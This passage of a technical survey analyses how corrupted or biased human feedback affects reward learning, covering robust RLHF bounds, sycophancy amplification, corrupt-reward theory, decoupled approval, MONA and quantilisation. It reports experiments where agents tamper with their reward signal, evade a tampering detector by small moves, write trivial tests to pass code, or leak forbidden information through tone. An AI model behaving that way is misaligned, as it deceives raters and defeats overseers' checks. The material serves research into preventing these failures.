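The constant κ (kappa) limits how far a score gap can move when the choice probabilities change. A change of one percentage point in the share choosing A moves the gap by 0.04 when the scores are tied but by 0.22 when they differ by 3, so the gap is more sensitive for lopsided pairs. The fourth root in the second row appears because the algorithm can compute how good a policy is under given scores but has to estimate the slope by trial. The third row uses a different algorithm that obtains the slope directly.

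All three bounds also assume enough comparisons to make sampling error negligible. The bound in the third row needs on the order of d⁴ν⁴/η² comparisons, which is a hundred million with ten features, ν = 1 and 1% corruption.

Uniform coverage allows only a small corrupted share when there are many features. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5η. If features have length at most 1, the squared difference between two answers is at most 4 and is spread over d directions, so ξ cannot exceed 4/d. The corrupted share can therefore be at most 0.8/d, which is 8% with 10 features and 0.08% with 1,000. A share of 10.5%, the running example's total error rate, would allow seven features, while the last layer of a language model has thousands. The bound's exponential factor is about 100 at 1% corruption. With ten features or more, the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss, unless its unstated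 constant is small. These theorems establish how the loss scales with the corrupted share, which is useful for comparing methods, but they give no guarantee for any real preference dataset.

They also assume that scores are linear in fixed features. Nika and colleagues obtained similar rates for several agents with separate preferences, but they know of no robust likelihood method that goes beyond generalised linear models. Mandal and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid-world and left language models to future work.

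### Other ways to set the budget

Corruption of a fixed share of labels is hard to handle because the number of bad labels grows as fast as the dataset. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the number grows more slowly. It gives each comparison its own error term inside the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ(r(A) − r(B) + error). Training fits the scores and the error terms together and penalizes each error term in proportion to its size, which keeps most of them at zero. In an ordinary reward model, a label that contradicts the scores by 3 points pushes them 1.9 times as hard as a label on a pair with equal scores. With a moderate penalty, the error term absorbs the difference and both labels push equally hard.

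Their theorem covers single-turn answers with a finite list of prompts and answers. If s of the n comparisons are outliers, the average squared error in the score gaps is of order

(s + number of prompt–answer combinations)/n

The error vanishes if s grows more slowly than n. If s grows as √n, for instance, there are about 32 bad labels in a thousand and 1,000 in a million. This assumption fails if raters make mistakes at a steady rate, because doubling the number of labels then doubles the number of bad ones.

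The theorem also doesn't show that the method's error terms help. It sets the penalty so high that raising an error term always adds more to the penalty than it improves the likelihood. Every estimated error term is therefore zero, and the method is the same as an ordinary fit that keeps the scores within bounds. The theorem thus shows that rare errors of limited size do little damage, whether or not the model includes error terms. In experiments with a tuned penalty, the DPO version of the method beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation, with Claude 3 as the judge.

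Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, cap the total number of flips while the system is still learning. In each of T rounds, a rater compares the system's latest output with a fixed reference, and an adversary who has seen the honest label may flip it, up to C times in all. A flip does most harm when it concerns features that the system has rarely tried, so the method gives such comparisons less weight. It sets each weight before the label arrives, which means that the adversary cannot influence it. For average reward, the total loss over all rounds is of order

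d√T + dC

times a constant that depends on how steeply raters' choices respond to quality. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 flips cost about as much as ordinary chance. The guarantee is weaker for a developer who cares about bad outcomes: if the goal is the average over the worst 5% of cases, the chance term grows 4.5 times and the flip term 20 times.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that at most K labels in a fixed dataset are flipped. In DPO with a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts its contribution to the slope of the loss by β times the feature difference between the two answers. The shift stays the same throughout training, and its size doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so a developer can compute in advance how much harm each flip could do. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the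 largest potential harm, whether or not anyone flipped their labels. A softer version gives those pairs less weight instead.

The deviation from clean training then comes from the information lost with the removed pairs and from the flips that survive among the rest. Yang and colleagues bound both and show that the total stays limited however long training runs, provided the parameters remain in a bounded region. But their explicit formula for the total is never smaller than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO. That bound is the sum of the K largest potential harms divided by the number of comparisons, and trimming improves on it only if the removed pairs carried much the same information as those that remain. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't rank methods, and in their experiments hard trimming helped most when the flips fell on high-impact pairs.

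| Budget | What the theorem guarantees | What the developer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| A share η of the data (Mandal and colleagues) | Lost reward shrinks with η, at a rate that depends on coverage | η, the features, and that coverage holds |
| s outliers among n comparisons (Bukharin and colleagues) | Score gaps become exact on well-covered pairs if s/n goes to zero | Limits on the size of scores and of errors, but not s |
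| C flips over T rounds (Ni and Lai) | Average loss per round goes to zero if C/T does | An upper limit on C, the features and the choice formula |
| K flips in a fixed dataset (Yang and colleagues) | The policy stays near the one that DPO would learn from clean labels, which may not be the best policy | An upper limit on K, and the features |

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure how large a corruption budget a method can tolerate by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968. A single extreme value can move an average any distance, so the average's breakdown point is effectively zero, while the median's is about one half. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved the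 same value as the median's for a broad class of estimators that limit the influence of any single observation.

No estimator can withstand corruption of half the data if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to its estimate. Suppose someone adds a million to five of ten ratings. The same altered dataset could have come from ten ratings that were all a million higher, with the other five lowered by a million. The estimates for the two original datasets differ by a million, but the altered dataset gives only one estimate. That estimate must be at least half a million away from the estimate for one of the originals. The argument works for any number in place of a million, so corrupting half the data can make the error arbitrarily large.

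For preference labels, the counterpart of the shift is swapping the two answers. If all raters prefer A and an attacker reverses half the labels, the data look the same as if all raters had preferred B and the attacker had reversed half of those labels. Neither answer has a majority, so a method that sides with the majority cannot tell which one the raters preferred.

Real tolerance is lower, because honest raters are rarely unanimous. If A leads by 1 point, it wins 73% of honest labels, and reversing 23% of the labels on that pair erases its majority. At a lead of 0.2 points, reversing 5% is enough. More dimensions can also lower the ceiling. Davies and Gather give a set of points in k dimensions for which the breakdown point of a natural class of estimators cannot exceed 1/(k + 1). Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point a very rough notion because it does not account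 for the data's distribution. The breakdown point also describes the dataset as a whole, and corrupted labels that make up far less than half of the dataset can still be most of the labels on particular prompts.

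## The view that raters have a stable bias towards agreement

A preference for agreement can have this effect on prompts that contain a false belief. Shapira and colleagues developed a theory of raters with this preference. In their theory, every label accurately records what the rater prefers, and the reward model learns those preferences correctly. Because the preferences themselves are biased, extra labels only help the reward model learn the bias more precisely.

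### Measuring the bias

The theory starts with an agreement indicator A, which is 1 if an answer endorses the belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. In the running example, the user might state that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, or imply it by asking which astronaut first saw it from there. A doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. A policy's sycophancy is the probability that it writes an answer with A = 1, averaged over prompts whose belief is false. This definition excludes factual errors made when the user has hinted at no view, which count as incompetence.

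Comparing two agreeing answers cannot show whether raters value agreement itself, and neither can comparing two correcting answers. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can raise one group's scores relative to the other's. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' choices on these pairs in the mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = average of log [P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

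The average covers mixed pairs that the starting model would write for a given prompt. If raters split 50/50 on every pair, B is zero. If they split 60/40 in favour of agreement, as in the running example, B is log 1.5, or 0.405.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model fitted to unlimited labels gives each mixed pair a score gap equal to its log-odds, so the average gap equals B. The reward model therefore scores agreement higher on average exactly when B is positive.

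That proof requires raters whose choices fit Bradley–Terry, and real choices can be inconsistent. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting answers in which some preferences run in a circle. B is 0.32, yet the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. For milder inconsistency they prove that

average gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.405 guarantees a reward for agreement as long as the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

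B can be positive both for a prompt that asserts a claim and for one that denies it, because the raters favour whatever the user seems to believe. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate therefore doesn't cancel the bias.

### How optimisation amplifies it

Let s = 1/β be the optimisation strength. The factor by which ideal training multiplies an answer's original probability is then w = e^(s × r), the answer's weight. The trained policy's agreement rate is the average of A × w divided by the average of w, with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting model's own agreement rate gives the covariance theorem:

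change in agreement = Cov(A, w) / average of w

Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. The derivation uses no special property of agreement, so the same formula predicts the change in any other measurable behaviour.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, then

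change in agreement = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀)

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, and every agreeing answer scores 0.405 above every correcting one. Setting the correcting answers' score to zero gives w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 1.5^s, where s is the strength. At strength 1, agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9 percentage points, to 39%. At strength 5, w₁ is 7.6 and agreement reaches 76%.

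| Starting model's agreement | At strength 1 | At strength 5 | At strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5% |

If a confident starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has few agreeing answers to promote, so agreement barely rises. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the amplification. That is fair at moderate optimisation strength, but each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of agreement by another 1.5, so hard enough optimisation can substantially raise agreement even in a model that starts at 1%.

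The raters have the same bias in every column of the table. Training does not change that bias, but its effect grows with stronger training. The effect also grows when training is repeated. Suppose a developer trains at strength 1, collects fresh labels on the new policy's answers and trains again from that policy. Agreement rises from 30% to 39% after one round, 49% after two and 76% after five, while raters still split 60/40 on every mixed pair.

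Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, observed this kind of growth with an AI rater whose instructions stayed the same during training. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, that were likely to make an AI rater favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on that rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After 10 training steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed with claims that called for correction 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite ones. The difference was 1.7 points after 500 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. The size of the effect is a poor guide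 to ordinary training, because the researchers chose the values to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. But the experiment complicates Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that their theory supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI oversight.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let U be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. Then

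change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

The power N − 1 appears because an answer wins only if all the other N − 1 draws score lower. As N grows, nearly all the weight falls on the top-ranked answers.

Only the order of the scores matters in this formula. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-N outputs a correction only when all N draws are corrections. With 30% agreement at the start, the output agrees with probability 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for four draws. A 51/49 preference for agreement would then give the same result as a 60/40 one. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, such as clarity, so the two groups' scores overlap and a smaller bias has a smaller effect.

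The best-of-N formula describes the selection exactly, apart from ties. The formula for training assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum of its objective, which real training only approximates. Both formulas connect the outcome to the raters' bias only if the reward model has learned from unlimited labels. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and over-optimisation could alter the predicted effect. In their test, the predicted direction held. Public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts with an injected bias, and best-of-N raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

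### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Agreement does not necessarily spread when raters usually prefer it, because B averages log-odds, which are far from zero when one side almost always wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something so absurd or dangerous that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.405 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.6 for the bad ones, so B is −0.09 and the reward model scores agreement lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority for agreement is.

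A negative B protects against rising agreement only under weak optimisation, where the average gap determines the direction of change. In this example, training first makes agreement rarer, mostly by suppressing the bad answers. Once their weight is close to zero, suppressing them further barely reduces agreement, while the ordinary agreeing answers keep gaining weight. Agreement ends up above its starting level at any strength beyond about 0.1. It rises from 30% to 37% at strength 1 and to 75% at strength 5.

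The reversal can also favour correction. Shapira and colleagues describe a case where all agreeing answers score 1, while most correcting answers score 0 and a few score much higher. If one correction in a hundred scores 10, corrections average 0.1, so weak optimisation increases agreement. Above a strength of about 0.4, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate and agreement falls below its starting level. To predict the effect of strong optimisation, a developer needs to know which answers score highest, which can't be determined from B alone.

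### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ (lambda) from the score of every agreeing answer when the user's belief is false. This multiplies the weight of those answers by e^(−sλ). Agreement stays at its starting level if the reduced weight equals the average weight of the corrections, which gives a closed formula:

λ = max(0, (1/s) × log(w₁/w₀))

In the simple 60/40 example, λ is 0.405 at every strength and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with the rare bad answers, λ is 0.30 at strength 1 and 0.38 at strength 5, so a developer who trains harder has to recompute λ. If training would lower agreement anyway, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

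The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy of any that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model. It stays close because the penalty scales down the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor. Relative probabilities within the agreeing answers and within the corrections don't change, so the policy keeps whatever else it learned about good answers in each group.

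This guarantee rules out an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. A model that endorses 30% of false beliefs before penalised training still endorses 30% afterwards. The theorem also doesn't limit the loss of true reward, unlike the bounds for random noise and worst-case corruption.

The formula also gives a different λ for each prompt. These values would take a lot of computation to find and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore offer a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement may still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

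To apply either version, the developer needs to know which beliefs are false, because penalizing agreement on every prompt would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. The developer also needs a reliable agreement detector, which Shapira and colleagues call the main challenge. Agreement is hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can softly endorse a belief through what it leaves out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an AI grader that, using reference information about each claim, matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of 299 answers.

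Optimisation exploits the errors of even a fairly accurate detector. Suppose a detector misses 8% of agreeing answers and makes no other errors. In the 60/40 example, the missed answers escape the penalty and keep their lead of 0.405, so agreement rises from 30% to 40% at strength 5 and to 70% at strength 10. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related problem with a reward built from separately graded criteria. Penalising sycophancy made the trained model less sensitive to users' stated opinions, but some sensitivity remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. If the grader mistakenly gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty favours that answer.

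Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. The closest test is an earlier paper, Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer is, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. Then they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one, and selected the answer with the highest reward from up to 32. As the number of answers grew, the user's opinion influenced the selected feedback more under the ordinary reward and less under the penalised one. This supports the general idea of penalising agreement, but it doesn't test the formula for λ, because the researchers set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb and because liking a poem is not a false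 belief.

Detectors based on activations have also given uneven results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took several reward models and removed the direction in their activations that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. On one benchmark, this cut the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter model favored wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. For a different model of the same size, tested on mathematics questions, the rate rose from 76% to 89%.

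A penalty that successfully corrects one bias can make others worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Optimisation had shifted from length to another feature that the reward model overvalued. They proved that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, even if the test set includes the true rewards. They recommend examining the answers that the policy writes after optimisation and tracking several biases at once. The agreement penalty could cause the same problem, because its guarantee covers only agreement.

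### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters could favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief and prefer the answer that matches it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found in human preference data that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views, but this fits either explanation.

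If shared belief matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is sure to hold the belief in it, while an independent rater might know better. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent raters do. The pleasure of validation should also strengthen the bias in people who rate answers to their own prompts, since they are the ones being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally.

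An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 gives the conjecture some practical support. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users gave to answers in their own conversations. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the users' ratings contributed.

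Comparisons between datasets are also suggestive but inconclusive. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves, while Community Alignment mixes raters' own prompts with prompts that the researchers supplied. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment the difference was −2 points. But for false claims from users who seemed open to correction, the difference was higher in Community Alignment, at +4.1 points compared with −3.5 in Chatbot Arena. The two datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and raters' countries, any of which could explain the contrast.

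The Community Alignment dataset allows a cleaner test. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, each participant first rated answers to supplied prompts, then wrote their own prompts and rated the answers to those. Researchers could estimate the mixed-pair bias separately for supplied and self-written prompts, with the same people and the same instructions, though they would have to match the prompts for topic and for how many contain false beliefs.

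## The view that some answers make the rating itself wrong

An answer can earn a better rating than it deserves by agreeing with the user, citing a paper that doesn't exist, or hiding a mistake in a derivation that few raters will follow. Everitt and colleagues cover all such cases with one model.

### The corrupt reward decision process

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. The extension gives every state s its own true reward, between 0 and 1, and its own corruption function C_s:

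observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into 1 when the robot is in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) defines a language model's states as all possible combinations of prompts and outputs. A persuasive wrong answer is a corrupt state. If an answer says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and quotes an invented astronaut, its true reward might be 0.1 and its observed reward 0.9.

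As in the boat race, the corruption function is fixed, so the language model can affect the amount of corruption only by choosing which answers to write. An overrated answer stays overrated by the same amount throughout training, and writing it doesn't change the rating of any other answer. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can alter the function itself, as a language model would if it changed its raters' beliefs.

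### Why no agent can solve the general problem

The standard measure of failure here is regret, which is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy that knows the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

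The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The mirror world's corruption function undoes that change and then applies the original corruption, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If its true rewards over t steps total G in the original world, they total t − G in the mirror world.

Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The best possible total in the mirror world is t − m. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m, the worst policy's regret in the original world, so at least one is at least half of that. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

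The robot can't solve the problem by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. Similarly, a developer who has only ratings and no assumptions about how they go wrong has no reason to trust low-rated answers more than high-rated ones.

### A few corrupt states are enough

An obvious response is to assume that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues allow at most q corrupt states and make the task easy in other ways. The agent can reach every state and stay there indefinitely. At least half of the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a quarter have 3/4 or more, and so on.

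Two sensible kinds of agent can still fail almost completely. One maximises observed reward. The other, a Bayesian agent, starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely, uses observed rewards to update them and maximises the true reward it expects.

Suppose six states have observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The reward maximiser settles in the sixth state. If the first and sixth states are corrupt, the sixth could really be worth 1/6 and the first could be worth 1, so the agent loses 5/6 at every step. The Bayesian agent may distrust the sixth state and pick another. But once it has visited every state, it learns nothing more from further visits, and its initial beliefs determine where it settles. Whichever state it chooses, its observations are consistent with a world in which at most two states are corrupt, the chosen state is worth 1/6 and another is worth 1. With n states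 the loss is 1 − 1/n, so two corrupt states in a thousand can make the agent lose 99.9% of the available reward.

This is a worst case, and the Bayesian agent can do better. It has the lowest possible regret when averaged over worlds weighted by its initial beliefs, so it does well if those beliefs are roughly right about where the corruption lies. A developer might know, for instance, that raters overrate invented citations, but would have to learn this from something other than the ratings. The reward maximiser has a worse problem because it seeks the highest observed reward, and inflated ratings tend to be high.

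### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also receive reports about other states. A report is wrong only if the agent receives it in a corrupt state, whichever state the report describes. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

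Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt:

| | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) only |

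With ordinary feedback, both states could be worth 0 if state 2 is corrupt, or both could be worth 1 if state 1 is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, any true values other than 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 would make both reports wrong, which would require two corrupt states.

In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state, where reports are always correct, or from more than 2q states. At most q of those states give wrong reports, so the correct reports, which all agree, form a majority. Once a Bayesian agent knows the true rewards, its average regret falls to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition if there is any corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state itself.

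In most rating pipelines, raters read an answer before scoring it, which exposes them to whatever makes it persuasive. A decoupled pipeline would separate the judgment from that exposure. One person could look up whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon before anyone sees the answers, and another could then check which answer matches what the first person found. An expert audit would serve as the safe observer.

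Adding raters alone doesn't meet the 2q condition. Five raters who read the same persuasive text are judging from the same corrupt state, so the theorem counts them as one observer. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption suits faulty sensors, and that mistaken human evaluations probably need a different analysis. This seriously limits how well the theorem applies to preference labels, because raters who share a misconception will misjudge an answer whichever state they judge it from.

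The learner also has to use the extra report well. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with a game in which one of two buttons gives a point and a reporter announces the results. If the announcements suddenly reverse, either the buttons have swapped or the reporter has started lying, and the logs look the same in both cases. Nik Khah then added one verified result, which is enough to distinguish the cases because a reporter who starts lying never stops. Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight language model, caught every lying reporter, but it called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time even when nothing in the game had changed. The model had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason first.

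### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their raters give each action a score, called approval, that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the score of its next action. In ordinary training, the agent executes an action before it is scored, so the action may tamper with the scoring. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent executes one, the rater scores the other, and training uses only that score.

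Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1, while a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes next. Ordinary training records 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering. Under decoupled approval, suppose a policy picks each action half the time. The executed action then tampers in half the steps, whichever action the rater is scoring, so both average scores rise by 5. Honesty averages 6 and tampering 5, preserving the correct gap of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without tampering if the added amount doesn't depend on which action the rater scores.

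The experiment used a 3D game about collecting apples, in which the positions of blocks recorded the score and the agent could push the blocks. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes. Training on approval alone cut this to 18%, and adding decoupling cut it to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that couldn't reach its training signal. Most of the improvement therefore came from using approval. Penalising the ordinary agent with a tampering detector didn't work, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. A program trained on the true rewards supplied the approval scores, so the experiment didn't test human judgment.

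The proof excludes what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the rater is scoring that same action. A persuasive wrong answer is this kind of action, because the rater has to read it to score it. Decoupled approval would help if, say, a friendly conversation made a rater more generous towards every later answer, but pairwise comparisons already deal with that case, since raising both answers' scores equally doesn't change which one wins. Decoupled approval is therefore more useful for agents that can interfere with the rating system than for ordinary preference training.

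*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a related method for tasks with several steps. The method trains each step on its immediate reward and on an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, but not on what happens later. In one task, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, followed by bad code that passed. The model trained with MONA wrote better code, because writing an easy test no longer brought it reward from the next step.

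MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because sycophancy takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that the model still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the rater than it is. The rater's forecast must also be independent of real outcomes. When they replaced the forecast with the result a second, frozen model got by finishing the task, the trained model cheated again. In a loan-review task, it was supposed to leave the applicant's nationality out of its summary, but it hinted at the nationality through the summary's tone, and the hints swayed the frozen model's decisions.

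A forecast from a learned model might introduce its own errors. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in a small grid-world where the agent can block a camera to score twice. The best run with learned approval showed no cheating but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The low figure probably reflects too little training, since that run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million.

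### Quantilisation

A developer who has only the ratings can still optimise for them less strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do so. In its model, a capable enough maximiser of an imperfect reward does worse than a policy that ignores the reward, unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information. A weaker optimiser can still gain from the same reward.

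Quantilisation limits optimisation by choosing at random among good options. In the simplest version, the agent of Everitt and colleagues visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ (delta). Write S for the total number of states. Because good states are plentiful, at least (1 − δ)S of them reach the threshold. At most q of those are corrupt, and in the worst case they are worth nothing. The rest are worth at least δ, so the average true reward is at least

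δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)S))

A higher threshold keeps only the better uncorrupted states in the pool, but it also shrinks the pool, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/S), which limits the average loss to 1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
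| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At 0.1% corruption, a loss of 0.06 is far smaller than the near-total loss of the other two agents. But random choice helps only if good options outnumber corrupt ones. In a grid-world with one corrupt tile and four good ones, a standard reward-maximising algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.009, while a quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the same quantiliser earned 0.05.

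Jessica Taylor's original quantiliser, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises, samples from a base distribution instead of counting states. For a language model, the natural base distribution is the starting model. The developer would draw many answers to a prompt from that model, keep the top-scoring 10% and output one at random. This makes any answer at most ten times as likely as under the starting model. If the starting model fools its raters with 0.1% of its answers, the quantiliser does so with at most 1%, however much the scores overrate those answers.

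Best-of-N selection has the same kind of bound. It can only output an answer it has drawn, so best-of-10 makes no answer more than ten times as likely. KL-penalised training has a much looser cap, about 22,000 times at a β of 0.1 if scores range over one point. The blog post *When to use quantilization* explains that a quantiliser gets the highest average score possible under a given cap. The post adds that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when hidden flaws can be arbitrarily bad and there are no hidden benefits. If the possible harm is limited, taking the top-scoring answer or imitating the starting model can have a better guarantee.

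Taylor also showed that quantilisers do badly when they choose repeatedly. If a model picks from its top 10% at each of ten turns, it can make a particular harmful conversation ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but the algorithm requires a finite set of states, and a conversation has far too many to list.

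*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer method related to quantilisation. A robot controller chose at random among 75 candidate actions, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. This helped only modestly, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task completion across all the types of scoring error. Such methods also lack the quantiliser's bound. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and many lead to the same corrupt one, so an agent that favours high-scoring actions ends up in the corrupt state almost every time.

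### Can there be at most q corrupt texts?

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Almost all are gibberish that raters would score correctly, so corrupt texts are a tiny share of the total. But for the same reason, good texts are nowhere near half of the total, and the bounds in the table don't apply. Everitt and colleagues have a more general bound that depends on the share of corrupt states among those above the threshold:

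loss ≤ 1 − δ × (1 − corrupt share above the threshold)

That share needn't be small. If a persuasive falsehood contains 20 words that each have a synonym, it has about a million versions, all of them corrupt states. True answers have many versions too, but a question with one correct answer can have many convincing wrong ones. In the running example, raters choose the flattering wrong answer in 60% of the mixed pairs. If wrong answers also make up 60% of the texts scoring above 0.9 on those prompts, the bound allows a loss of 0.64.

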